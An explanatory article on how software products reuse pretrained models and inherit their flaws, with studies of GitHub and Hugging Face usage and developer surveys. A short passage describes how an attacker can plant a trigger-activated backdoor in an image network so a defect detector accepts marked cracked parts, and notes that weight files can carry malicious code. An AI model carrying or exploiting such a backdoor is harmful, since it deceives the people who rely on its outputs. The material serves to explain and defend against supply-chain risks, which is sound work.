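# Reuse of pretrained models in software, and the flaws that products inherit

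## How a pretrained model becomes part of a product

A pretrained model is a neural network that someone has trained on a large general dataset and offers for others to use or adapt. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Most teams that put AI into a product start from weights that another organisation made. Engineers call the original model and its maker upstream, and call whatever is built on it and whoever builds it downstream. *From Release to Adoption* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2025) defines downstream developers as practitioners who reuse pretrained models in their own software without having contributed to the models' development. The model that a product starts from is its base model. It usually comes from a model hub, a website that offers pretrained models for download. Hugging Face is the largest such hub.

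*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained models with ordinary software libraries. Both are parts that a project needs but somebody else made. A patient reader can work out what a library does from its code. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can tell what it will do with a given picture or sentence by reading millions or billions of numbers.

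Reusing a pretrained model takes little compute because most of the computation was done in the original training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two language models whose weights the company released for download. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. The smaller one needed almost ten times fewer, which is still more than two decades on a single H100. In *Fine-tuning a Multilingual Reasoner with Hugging Face*, Beeching, Gallouédec and Tunstall fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to reason in several languages with 1,000 training examples and about 18 minutes on one H100.

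Reusing a pretrained model also reduces the training data needed. Chilamkurthy (2017), in *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial*, notes that few people train an image network from scratch because few have enough pictures. ImageNet, the usual starting dataset, has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The tutorial's task is to tell ants from bees, with about 120 training photographs of each. After 35 seconds of training on a graphics processor, a network pretrained on ImageNet classified about 93 percent of the validation images correctly. This is an easy case because the ant and bee pictures are themselves a small part of ImageNet. Photographs of damaged steel differ more from the images the network was pretrained on.

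### A defect detector

Factories rarely have large sets of labelled defects, because somebody has to find and mark each one. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026), a study from the tyre maker Michelin and the Université Clermont Auvergne, gives this as the reason industrial inspection has long started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) built a working prototype this way in *RobustDefect-LLM*, and they describe it in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

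The two engineers began with four image networks pretrained on ImageNet and a public dataset of 1,799 greyscale pictures of steel surfaces with six kinds of defect, such as scratches, inclusions and rolled-in scale. They set aside 270 images for choosing between models and another 270 for a final test, and trained on the remaining 1,259. They copied the single grey channel into three, resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and shifted the brightness values by ImageNet's averages, because the networks had learned from colour photographs in that format. The finished product has to prepare each new picture the same way.

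Next they replaced each network's last layer, which sorted images into ImageNet's categories, with a new one that had six outputs. Then they trained every layer further on the steel pictures. For MobileNetV3-Large, a compact network of about four million weights, this took 42 minutes on a MacBook Air. On the images reserved for choosing among the four candidates, two networks reached 100 percent accuracy, one reached 94 and one 81, though each had a single training run, so luck may account for part of the gap. The two engineers picked MobileNetV3-Large, which then classified 268 of the 270 test images correctly. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports much the same routine from engineers' own accounts. They decide whether reuse suits the task, download a few models, fine-tune, test and compare them, and deploy the best one.

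A classifier needs other software around it to become a product. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added a server program, a database, a mobile app and fixed rules for acting on the classifier's answers. If the network's score for its top answer is below 0.90, or leads the second answer by less than 0.10, a person has to review the result. Otherwise the app recommends accepting, reworking or rejecting the part, depending on how serious that type of defect is. Under these strict thresholds, only 33 of the 270 test images got an automatic decision, all of them correct, and the other 237 went to human review. A second pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.1, writes the inspection report. The server checks the text against the recorded result and substitutes a fixed template if the two disagree.

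The prototype also has a fault that did not come from ImageNet. Its steel dataset contains no pictures of defect-free steel, so the network must assign some defect to every image, and "accept" means only that the defect looks minor. Separately, when the engineers artificially degraded the test images, accuracy fell to 88 percent at mild intensity and below 40 percent at stronger ones. They did not train a network from scratch for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this weakness came from the base model.

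### A support assistant

A shop that sells in several countries might want an assistant that answers customers in their own language. It could start from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and modify its weights. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, and the model runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. The shop's developers can follow the tutorial by Beeching and colleagues almost line by line, replacing its examples with conversations from their own help desk.

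They download the weights and, before changing anything, ask the model a few questions to see what it does by default. In the tutorial, it reasons in English about a Spanish question and then answers in Spanish. Then they convert the training conversations into the message format on which OpenAI trained the model, which marks where each message begins and who is speaking. The format matters because the model learned during training to rank instructions by their source, so that the developer's message outranks the customer's. When the shop writes "never promise a refund" into the developer message, it relies on OpenAI's training to make the model follow that rule, and no code in the shop's software enforces it.

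The tutorial keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which is then merged into the model so that it runs faster. *Pramana* (2026), a project that fine-tuned language models for a style of formal reasoning, documents the next step, release. Its developers published two versions on Hugging Face: the adapter alone, a small download that works only with the base model, and a standalone model with the adapter merged in. They repeated the full evaluation after merging and made a 4-bit compressed copy for ordinary computers. For each repository, they also wrote a model card, a document that describes a model's training, uses and limits.

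The shop still has to connect the model to its order system and decide what happens when an answer looks wrong. OpenAI warns in its model card that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products.

Yasmin and colleagues studied open-source projects of both kinds and divide this work into ten stages: loading the model, adapting its structure, preparing data, writing prompts, constructing features, fine-tuning, running the model on new inputs, cleaning up its output, evaluating that output and delivering it to users. Few projects need all ten. For example, a steel classifier needs no prompts, and a developer who is satisfied with a model as it comes can skip fine-tuning.

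### The ways of adapting a model

Fine-tuning means further training a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. How much of the base model remains depends on how a team fine-tunes it.

In fixed-feature reuse, developers freeze all the pretrained weights and train only a new output layer. Chilamkurthy also solved the ants-and-bees task this way, and the model classified about three more validation images correctly than with full fine-tuning, a difference too small to mean anything. The new layer can only recombine features that the base model already computes, so it cannot make a distinction that is missing from those features.

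Full fine-tuning can change every weight, as in the steel detector. Only the architecture and the input format are sure to stay the same. The training steps are small and start from the upstream values, so the finished weights still depend on those values. Gharbage and colleagues found that the effect of the starting weights varies with the images. On ordinary colour pictures, networks from the newer DINOv3 family had no clear advantage over ImageNet networks while frozen, but gave better results after full fine-tuning. On X-ray images, the ImageNet networks did better in both cases. Developers can also freeze the lower layers and train only the upper ones.

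Adapters add new weights beside the old ones. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for Low-Rank Adaptation. Take one layer of the network, whose weights form a matrix $W$. LoRA keeps $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with

$$W' = W + sBA,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ is a square matrix with 2,880 rows and columns, it holds about 8.3 million numbers. With the thickness of 8 that Beeching and colleagues used, $B$ and $A$ together hold 46,080, about one for every 180 in $W$. As long as the adapter remains a separate file, the base model is untouched, and deleting the adapter brings back the original behaviour. Once a developer folds the adapter in, only $W'$ is left, and recovering $W$ takes a copy of the base model or of the adapter.

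Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. OpenAI stores more than 90 percent of gpt-oss's weights at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model takes up 60.8 GiB instead of the roughly 218 GiB it would need at 16 bits per weight. Quantization keeps the architecture and the number of weights but slightly changes nearly every value. If a team trains an adapter, merges it into the base model and then quantizes the result, the released weights differ from the trained ones, and tests of the trained version do not establish how the released one behaves. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. QLoRA trains the adapter alongside a base model already frozen at 4 bits and keeps the two separate. Merge-aware fine-tuning rounds the merged weights, $W + sBA$, during training, so the trained and released models are the same.

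Besides folding in an adapter, merging can mean combining separately trained networks directly in their weights, with no further training data and little or no optimization (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*). Suppose one team has fine-tuned a base model for French and another has fine-tuned the same base for arithmetic. Subtracting the base weights from each version leaves two sets of differences, which Crisostomi calls task vectors. Adding both to the base weights gives a single model that does both tasks, if the changes do not interfere with each other. Because the sum includes the full base weights and both sets of changes, the merged model may inherit flaws from the base or from either fine-tuned version.

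Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student need not reuse the teacher's weights and may have a quite different architecture. The DINOv3 networks in the Michelin study are small students distilled from a much larger model. The usual records of model lineage therefore miss distillation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights and then adds training, quantization or merging. By that rule, a student trained from fresh weights has no base model, however closely it copies its teacher.

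### Downloading the weights or calling an interface

Many products use a model without having its weights. The software sends text or images to a company's servers through a programming interface (an API), usually for a fee, and gets the model's output back. The company keeps the weights and can filter the model's inputs and outputs, replace the model, or cut off a customer. The customer cannot examine the model's internals and can adapt it only as far as the company allows.

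Downloading the weights reverses nearly all of this. OpenAI says of gpt-oss that once the weights are released, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access, and a determined attacker can train the safety behaviour away. For the shop with the support assistant, this also means that nobody else can switch off its model. The shop can tie its software to one exact version, since Hugging Face lets developers specify a revision. But if it has pinned an old version or fine-tuned its own copy, it will not receive repairs that the model's maker publishes later.

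The steel detector runs its classifier on the team's own machine, but its Llama model runs on the servers of a company called Groq, even though Llama's weights are open. When Groq's service is down, the detector uses the fixed report template instead.

### What a product can inherit

Some flaws come unintentionally from the training data. Suppose a language model is trained on text that mostly describes nurses as women. A hospital supplier builds its support assistant on that model, and the assistant addresses a male nurse as "Ms", even though it didn't learn to do so from the supplier's own conversations.

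An attacker can also deliberately give a model a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, they might upload an image network that computes the same internal features for any picture with a small printed square in one corner. If a steel defect detector built on this network kept the backdoor, it would put every marked part in the same class. If that class were "scratches", which Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's rules treat as minor, the app would accept a marked part with high confidence even if it were cracked. Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor because their pictures don't contain the square.

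Some file formats for storing weights can hold code that runs when someone opens the file, so an engineer who loads a downloaded model just to try it could give an attacker the passwords on her computer. Chilamkurthy's tutorial guards against this by loading its saved weights with a setting that accepts only weights. A file with malicious code may still contain a model that works perfectly, and fine-tuning the model offers no protection because the code runs on loading. A team that calls a model through an interface never opens the weight file, so it avoids this risk but is still exposed to whatever the model learned or had planted in it.

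Banyongrakkul and colleagues observe that developers often treat pretrained models as opaque components, with minimal documentation and no standard way of numbering versions. Suppose the shop had chosen a merged model from a hub instead of gpt-oss, and the model's card listed only one of its three parents. If researchers found a backdoor in one of the other two a year later, the shop's assistant might be affected, but the shop could not tell from the card that the warning applied to its model.

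## Counts from code repositories and model hubs

Researchers can estimate how many open-source projects start from somebody else's model, and so could inherit its flaws, by searching public code for the commands that load pretrained models. In a sample of 2,928 open-source AI projects, 41 percent contain such a command. About 28 percent load models outside tests and demonstrations, though that figure may be too low. Only the companies concerned can run the same search on commercial software.

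### The share of projects that load a pretrained model

In *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) collected the sample from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code in repositories, one for each project. They started with the 754,161 repositories that depend on at least one of three machine-learning libraries: PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are used to build neural networks, and scikit-learn, which offers mostly older statistical methods. Of these, 405,091 were written mainly in Python. The researchers then removed copies of other projects, projects with fewer than 100 stars (which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow) and projects with fewer than 5,000 lines of Python. This left 2,928 repositories, about one in 138 of those written mainly in Python.

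To detect pretrained models, the researchers collected loading commands from the documentation of eight model hubs. A typical command is `from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")`, which fetches BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. An automated search found such commands in 1,209 projects, or 41 percent. Those projects contained 29 loading commands on average but may have used fewer models, because developers often load the parts of one model separately.

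A loading command shows only that some part of a project can fetch a pretrained model. A library for training networks might fetch BERT in its automatic tests but deliver no model to its users. Sens and colleagues therefore sorted the files with loading commands by folder name. They report that 809 of the 2,928 systems, or 28 percent, load models for neither testing nor demonstration. Another 80 load them only in demonstration folders.

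The wording leaves open whether the 809 include projects that load a model in both their main code and their tests. If they do, the other 400 of the 1,209 projects load models only in test or demonstration folders, and the average share of loading files outside such folders can be at most 67 percent. The researchers put that share at 82 percent per system. If this is an average over systems, the 809 are more likely the projects that load models only in ordinary folders. Up to 320 others could then load them in both places, and the share would rise to as much as 39 percent.

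The filters also affect the result, and not always in the same direction. The 5,000-line minimum excludes projects that wrap a downloaded model in 300 lines of code and a web page, and reuse may well be most common in small projects like these. But it also excludes student exercises that fit a simple model with scikit-learn and download nothing. The star requirement probably has effects in both directions too, since it excludes obscure projects of every kind.

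The mix of libraries suggests that, overall, the filters raised the share of repositories that use pretrained models. About 62 percent of the original 754,161 repositories depended on scikit-learn and 34 percent on PyTorch, compared with 52 and 78 percent in the final sample. Since hubs offer mostly neural networks, a sample with more PyTorch projects will contain more pretrained models. The comparison is loose because the original set includes projects in other programming languages. However, requiring one of the three libraries could lower the share by excluding projects that run their models with other software.

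The search also misses pretrained models that developers keep as files inside the project instead of fetching them from a hub. Sens and colleagues read the code of 26 applications and found that seven stored pretrained models locally. Some of those seven also fetched models from elsewhere.

The researchers found those 26 applications by classifying a random 160 of the 2,928 systems. Of these, 62 percent were libraries for other programmers, and only 20 percent were applications that a person without programming skills could use. Among the 26, eleven used pretrained models as they came, seven fine-tuned them, and eleven used models their developers had built. Some did more than one, but at least 15 of the 26 must have started from a pretrained model. That is 58 percent, well above the 41 percent for the whole sample, though 26 applications are too few for a reliable estimate.

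Developers also reuse one another's model code without the weights. Sens and colleagues found that 1,690 of the systems (58 percent) contained code defining a neural network that matched code in another project. Copying this code reproduces the network's design and any programming mistakes in the code, but not biases or backdoors, which are in the weights. The 58 percent therefore doesn't measure how many projects could inherit a flaw that a model learned in training.

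### Which models projects load, in vision and in language

The 41 percent covers images, text and everything else together. *PeaTMOSS* (Jiang, Yasmin and colleagues, 2024) gives figures that separate them. The PeaTMOSS dataset links models on two hubs, Hugging Face and the smaller PyTorch Hub, to the GitHub repositories that loaded them as of summer 2023.

In an earlier *PeaTMOSS* paper, Jiang, Jones and colleagues (2023) report that a text search of public code for commands that load pretrained models found 36,251 repositories. A program that analyses the structure of code then discarded false matches, such as commented-out commands, leaving 28,575. The researchers did not count projects that load no model, so this total does not show how common reuse is.

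The program could also identify which models 15,129 of the 28,575 repositories load, 2,530 different models in all. It could do so only where the model's name appears in the code as fixed text. Other projects take the name from a settings file or let the user type it in. If somebody discovers a flaw in a model and wants to warn the projects that use it, a search of this kind would fail to show which models nearly half of the repositories load.

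Projects used 2,530 models, less than one percent of the 281,638 on Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub. PyTorch Hub had only 362 models and Hugging Face had more than 281,000, but roughly 7,300 repositories loaded models from PyTorch Hub and about 8,400 from Hugging Face. A fault in one PyTorch Hub model could therefore reach many projects. The dataset does not record whether a security scanner had flagged any of the models.

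The two hubs host models for different fields. The table gives the shares of language and vision models. The rest are mostly audio models and multimodal models, which combine text with images or sound.

| What the researchers counted, 2023 | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face | 60.3% | about 5% |
| Models on PyTorch Hub | about 16% | 56.1% |
| Repositories that load models from Hugging Face | 75.4% | 6.3% |
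| Repositories that load models from PyTorch Hub | 2.2% | 96.0% |

In total, about 7,500 repositories loaded vision models and about 6,500 loaded language models, so the steel defect detector, with its ImageNet network, was about as typical in 2023 as a project built on BERT. Looking only at Hugging Face would have given the impression that pretrained models were mainly used for language.

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, counted 1,805,282 models on Hugging Face in June 2025, more than six times as many as in PeaTMOSS. They also searched public GitHub code in June and July 2025 and found 239,586 repositories with text that looked like a command to load a model. They kept only Python projects with at least five stars or five copies by other users, some activity since the start of 2025, and no sign of being a tutorial or homework. That left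 10,260 projects. By analyzing the code, they confirmed that 4,067 of these load identifiable models from Hugging Face.

These totals were counted differently from the 28,575 of 2023, so they don't show whether reuse has grown or fallen since then. The 239,586 are unconfirmed matches with no minimum of popularity. When the researchers checked 383 matching files from the narrower set by hand, 19 percent were false alarms. The 4,067 met strict requirements on activity and on naming the model, while PeaTMOSS had no such requirement on activity. Neither total is a share of all projects, so the 41 percent that Sens and colleagues found is still the better estimate of how common reuse is. That share may well be higher now that hubs offer so many more models, but the 2025 counts do not show whether it is.

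### What the models do inside a project

The steel detector and the support assistant use their models quite differently. To find out which uses are common, Yasmin and colleagues randomly sampled 650 projects from the PeaTMOSS repositories with at least 100 stars, taking some from each hub. They read each project's introductory page and excluded tools for working with models, teaching material and similar projects. The remaining 401, about three in five, used pretrained models for their own main function, such as generating speech or recognising objects.

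The 401 projects used 381 different models, of which 44 percent were for language, 36 percent for vision and 13 percent multimodal. The researchers sorted each use of a model into one of three kinds.

In 59 percent of cases, the model served as a feature extractor, turning an input into a list of numbers that other software could search, compare or rank. A shop might use one to find products that look like a customer's photograph. If the model gives two different products nearly the same numbers, the search will confuse them, however carefully developers write the rest of the software.

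Another 21 percent of uses were discriminative, meaning the model made a prediction, such as the type of defect in a steel part. The remaining 20 percent were generative, meaning the model produced new text, images or code. These shares describe popular projects from 2023, with files as they stood in February 2024, and generative uses have probably become more common since. The researchers classified uses by the model's role, regardless of how developers trained it. For example, a team may freeze all the weights of a feature extractor or fine-tune them.

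Yasmin and colleagues found more than one pretrained model in 208 of the 401 projects. In 149 projects, some of the models were alternatives for the same job, such as a small version and a large one. In 92, models did different jobs, such as transcribing speech and then interpreting the text. Some projects fell into both groups. A security flaw in an alternative model reaches only the users who select it, whereas a flaw in a model with its own job in a chain reaches every user.

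In 200 projects, models also influenced one another directly. The most common form, at 45 percent of the interactions, was feedback during training, in which a pretrained model scores another model's output and training pushes that other model towards higher scores. For instance, a developer can train an image generator using scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a caption. The generator then learns to make pictures that CLIP rates highly, even if its own weights were trained from scratch. If CLIP rates pictures of male doctors as better matches for "a doctor", the generator could acquire that preference.

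In 236 of the 401 projects, the models were named only in the source code, and just 85 projects named all of their models in documentation or configuration files. Only 47 projects, or 12 percent, specified a particular version of a model. Without a specified version, a program loads whatever the hub currently offers under that name. It might pick up a fix from the model's maker, or a change that makes the product worse, without any change to the project's own code.

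### Family trees on Hugging Face

A model on Hugging Face may derive from another model there, which may derive from a third, and these links form a family tree. If the tree were complete, a developer who heard about a backdoor in one model could look up every model that descends from it.

Jiang and colleagues took a step towards such a tree. They used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to extract details such as the training data, licence and base model from the model cards of models with more than 50 monthly downloads. It identified 8,829 links between a model and its base. On 50 cards that the researchers had labelled by hand, about 94 percent of the details it extracted were correct.

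Of the 11,975 model cards that the researchers could still download, roughly 8,600 listed a base model, but only about 2,100 mentioned limitations or biases. A developer who reads a card will therefore usually learn what the model was built from, but seldom learn about its flaws. Another 2,321 models, about one in six of the original set, had disappeared from the hub before the researchers collected the cards. A product may keep running on a saved copy of one of these models, but its developers can no longer check the model's origin on the hub.

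Each of the 8,829 links connects a model to its direct parent, and it exists only if the uploader recorded it. If a merged model's card omits a parent, the tree lacks that parent and its ancestors. The teachers of distilled models are often missing too.

Researchers also use the word "family" in a looser sense. Yasmin and colleagues sorted their 381 models into 79 families by architecture and main pretraining task. BERT's family was the largest with 46 models, followed by those of ResNet and ViT, two designs for image networks, with 40 and 35. Members of such a family need not descend from one another. For example, RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT, but its makers trained it from scratch, so a backdoor in BERT's weights would not be in RoBERTa. A model made by fine-tuning BERT on legal documents belongs to the same family but starts from BERT's weights, so it might well contain the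 backdoor.

### How often projects change their models

How long a flaw stays in a product depends partly on whether its developers replace the model. Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied this by following projects from one release to the next. From their 4,067 confirmed projects, they selected those with regular, consistently numbered releases, which left 4,988 releases in 323 projects. Their main comparison covers 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 of these projects, starting when each project first used a pretrained model. For each pair, they compared the names of the models that the code loads. They also compared ordinary software libraries, using the files in which Python projects list the libraries they need.

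Models changed in 14.4 percent of the pairs and libraries in 38.1 percent, so models changed a little over a third as often. Almost all changes to models were additions:

| Type of change | Models (1,426 changes) | Libraries (14,413 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removal | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacement by another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| New version of the same one | not counted | 38.9% |

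In more than half of the release histories, the models did not change after the first adoption. Where the number of models grew, the typical project ended up with twice as many as it had started with. Projects added more models late than early, with 8 percent of additions in the first sixth of a project's releases and 22.5 percent in the last sixth.

Some of the difference between models and libraries comes from how the researchers counted. A project lists a library once, however many parts of the program use it. But if the code loads BERT in three places and the next release loads it in four, the researchers count an addition, even though the project has no new model. The BERT version in the loading command quoted above had the most additions, 86 across 34 release histories. Stanza, a language-processing toolkit, came second although it appeared in only two histories. The 88.6 percent therefore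 overstates how often developers bring in a model they had not used before.

The lack of a category for new model versions may matter more. Upgrades to newer versions made up 38.9 percent of library changes, but the researchers could not count these for models because they tracked only names. If a model's maker uploads new weights under the old name, a project that has not fixed a version may start using them without any change to its code. Models could therefore change considerably more often than the code shows. Even excluding version upgrades, libraries had 8,805 changes, about six times as many as models. Projects usually need many more libraries than models, which may explain part of that gap.

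The evidence that projects rarely remove a model is stronger. Only 37 of the 451 release histories contained a removal, compared with 160 for libraries. In 23 histories, developers replaced one model with another. A product that starts with a flawed model is therefore likely to still have it several releases later, unless the model's maker repairs it under the same name and the product downloads the repaired version. The 323 projects are more active and better organised than the other confirmed projects. Less active projects might replace models even less often, but the data don't show whether they do.

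Developers gave a reason for only 23 percent of the changes to models, or 328 changes, and the researchers sorted those reasons into 20 groups. Of these changes, 120 were for new functions, including 62 for vision tasks and 35 for language tasks. Another 107 were for testing. One project, for example, added several multilingual models to check that its software split text correctly in nine African languages. Changes like these increase the number of models in a project's code but not the number that reach users. Four changes were made because of poor or inconsistent output, and no group covered bias or security flaws in the model. Developers may have had such reasons for some of the changes they didn't explain.

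### What repository counts leave out

All these studies examined public code, most of it in Python. Outsiders learn what companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor build their products on only when those companies publish it. Private code could contain more or fewer pretrained models than public code. Large companies can afford to train their own models, but a team with a deadline has good reason to use one that already works.

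The searches also miss models that a product reaches through a paid interface, because the product never loads any weights. In the steel detector, a search could find the command that loads MobileNetV3-Large but not the use of Llama, which runs on Groq's servers. A support assistant that sends every question to a hosted model would not appear in the counts at all. The searches probably miss more language models than vision models. An image classifier with four million weights runs on a laptop, whereas the largest language models need expensive hardware, and the makers of many of them don't release the weights. The near balance between vision and language in PeaTMOSS therefore probably understates how much software relies on pretrained language models.

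Measuring the use of hosted models requires data on traffic. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, can count the tokens, or fragments of words, that each model processes and calculate its share of the total. Because all of these requests go to pretrained models, the shares measure how usage divides among models, not what fraction of products use one. Token counts also give more weight to heavier use. A single application that summarises long documents all day can produce more traffic than thousands of small ones, while a count of repositories gives each project the same weight. OpenRouter's totals also exclude requests sent elsewhere, such as those a company sends directly to OpenAI or a shop sends to gpt-oss-20b running on its own computer.

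## What developers and companies say about choosing and checking models

A project's code shows which models it loads, but seldom why its developers chose them or what they tested beforehand. Researchers have therefore interviewed and surveyed developers, and read the complaints people file about software built on pretrained models. In 2026, two US House committees also questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool about the models in their products. Developers commonly say they try a model before relying on it. Fewer than a third say they have traced a model back beyond its immediate parent, and fewer still inspect its weights.

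### How developers choose a model

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* uses interviews with 12 practitioners who work with Hugging Face models to identify what makes a model easier to reuse. Its list includes a known origin, reproducible results, and the ability to run on different systems.

The practitioners also described three difficulties: information they need about a model may be missing, the model may perform worse than its maker claims, and it may carry risks. For example, an engineer choosing a network for a steel defect detector might find that the model's page does not say which images it was trained on. The researchers then found evidence of all three difficulties in measurements across Hugging Face. But interviews with 12 people cannot show how often each difficulty arises.

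In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed a larger group for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026). They heard from 50 people who had published language models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who had used Hugging Face models in applications on GitHub. The two groups overlap in what they do, since 60 percent of the publishers called themselves model integrators. Both groups rated how much ten kinds of information matter when they choose a model. The table shows the share who called an item critical, for eight of the ten.

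| Information about the model | Model publishers | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Name of the base model | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Example code | 9.8% | 22.2% |
| Well-known maker | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| "Likes" on the hub | 2.4% | 8.3% |

Size probably comes first because it determines whether a model will run on the hardware a team has. The groups differ most on the base model, which nearly half of the publishers but only a quarter of the downstream developers called critical. Downstream developers, who are closest to the finished product, therefore seem to care less about where a model came from.

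About 40 percent of the downstream developers called choosing a model easy or extremely easy, 51 percent were neutral and 9 percent called it hard. Ajibode and colleagues think those who find it easy have learned to work around poor documentation. But the answers would be the same if those developers needed little information or had never had trouble with a model.

### Which checks developers make and which they skip

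The survey also asked people to name the three risks that concern them most when they reuse a model. Among downstream developers, 42 percent chose performance that falls short of the maker's claims, 32 percent incomplete documentation and 25 percent results they cannot reproduce. Another 20 percent chose hidden bias, 20 percent problems with the training data and 19 percent security vulnerabilities. Only 6 percent chose undocumented models further upstream.

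Model publishers worried more about flaws that a product could inherit. Bias, training-data problems and false performance claims were each picked by 32 percent of them. Respondents could pick at most three risks, so a low figure may mean only that other problems were more pressing. For example, a developer whose model keeps running out of memory may well care about bias but not pick it.

Developers say that when a model's documentation has gaps, they look through its code repository, the scientific paper and online discussions, then run small tests of their own. If they are still unsure, many drop the model and try another. One developer said they would keep a poorly documented model out of production and use it only as a baseline for experiments.

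Small tests like these can reveal slow responses, heavy memory use and wrong answers on the developer's own data, but they would not reveal a planted backdoor. They can reveal bias only if someone thinks to test for it. The hospital supplier whose assistant calls a male nurse "Ms" would find the error only if its test questions included male nurses.

Developers check the base model mostly by reading about it. Among the downstream developers, 40 percent rely on tags and model cards on the hub, 35 percent on academic publications and 24 percent on the reputation of the organisation behind the model. These methods all depend on people upstream having given accurate and complete information. Only 15 percent examine the model directly, by auditing it or inspecting its weights, and 12 percent do not verify its origin at all. Publishers do more checking of every kind, but only 24 percent of them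 examine the model directly.

Only 31 percent of the downstream developers and 28 percent of the publishers had managed to trace a model back beyond its immediate parent. About one in seven in each group use software made for tracing models, and they complain that it cannot handle inconsistent names and scattered records. When asked what makes tracing difficult, 45 percent of the downstream developers cited undocumented base models, and 42 percent cited information spread over several websites.

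Ajibode and colleagues conclude that developers rarely trace models because the records are poor, not because they lack interest. In their own data, though, three quarters of downstream developers did not rate the name of the base model as critical, and hardly any put undocumented upstream models among their top three risks. Poor records may explain why developers who try to trace a model fail, but some developers may not try at all.

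The survey also asked what people do when they suspect a bias or security flaw in a model they have built on. Publishers and downstream developers both rely mainly on testing how their own model behaves. Publishers also trace which of their models depend on the faulty one, while downstream developers concentrate on limiting the damage and checking that a repair has worked. One respondent described containing the problem, classifying it, evaluating it and then changing the model if needed, but withheld the details as trade secrets.

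Testing works well when the flaw is known. If someone reports that a base model favours male doctors, the developer can test the product for that bias. Developers seem to replace models less often than their answers suggest. Banyongrakkul and colleagues followed projects from release to release and found that few ever replaced a model, although most of the developers may never have learned of a flaw that called for it.

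### What model cards leave out

Only 22 percent of model publishers said that they fully document more than four fifths of the models they release. Of the obstacles, 64 percent said that time pressure always or often stops them, and 38 percent named the difficulty of capturing every technical detail. No clear standard for what to include was a problem for 28 percent, and the same share saw little demand for detail, although downstream developers rated documentation among their most important criteria.

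Commercial secrecy ranked low among the reasons publishers gave for holding back details. About 10 percent said they often or always do so because the base model is proprietary, and 13 percent because competitors might benefit. But most of these publishers are small, with 64 percent releasing one to five models a year. A company that sells access to its best models may have more to hide, and people may be more willing to admit to haste than to secrecy.

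Some information exists but is not where developers look for it. Two thirds of the publishers put training settings in a repository's README file, its introductory text page, but 42 percent of downstream developers expect them in a separate configuration file, which makes the training easier to repeat. Ajibode and colleagues found statistically significant differences of this kind for 16 of the 20 types of information they asked about.

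Some of these differences may not matter. For example, publishers mostly record test results in the README, while the largest group of downstream developers expects them in the model card. On Hugging Face, the README file is the model card, so the two groups may be using different names for the same page.

Missing information about flaws is a more serious gap. The model cards in the PeaTMOSS dataset named a base model about four times as often as they mentioned limitations or biases. The time pressure that publishers complain about may explain the difference, since describing a model's biases requires designing and running a test, while naming the base model takes one line.

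Even a complete model card can be wrong. One downstream developer reported that "many models did not match the performance that the official docs claimed". This can happen without dishonesty if the maker tested the model on cleaner data than the customer uses. For instance, photographs from a factory camera may be darker than those in the test set.

### Who answered the survey

All these percentages come from small numbers of people. Ajibode and colleagues identified 90,351 people or organisations that had contributed language models to Hugging Face, but found public email addresses for only 5,981 of them. They invited 697 and got 50 answers, a response rate of about 7 percent. They also sent 1,838 invitations to downstream developers on GitHub and got 95 answers, about 5 percent. Nearly half of the emails went unopened.

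Many respondents also skipped questions. The paper reports in one place that 51.4 percent of downstream developers were neutral about the ease of choosing a model, and in another that 37.9 percent were. Those figures fit 36 of the 70 people who answered and 36 of all 95. If the 31 percent who had traced a model past its parent is also a share of 70, it represents about 22 people.

It is hard to know in which direction any error lies. Developers with bad experiences have a reason to answer a survey about documentation and risk, which would exaggerate the problems. Careful developers may also be more willing to spend 15 to 20 minutes on such questions, and people tend to describe their own habits generously. Both tendencies would make checking look more common than it is, so the low figures for inspecting weights and tracing origins are, if anything, probably too high.

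The survey covered only language models. It offers no evidence on how a team that builds a defect detector checks an image network.

### Problems that developers report in public

Developers also describe their difficulties when they ask for help. These requests avoid some of the weaknesses of a survey because they are not written to impress a researcher. Tan and colleagues (2024) studied questions about pretrained models on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. According to a summary by Banyongrakkul and colleagues, people struggled with managing models over their lifetime, fine-tuning them and interpreting their output. Banyongrakkul and colleagues object that such questions are often separated from the real project in which the problem arose.

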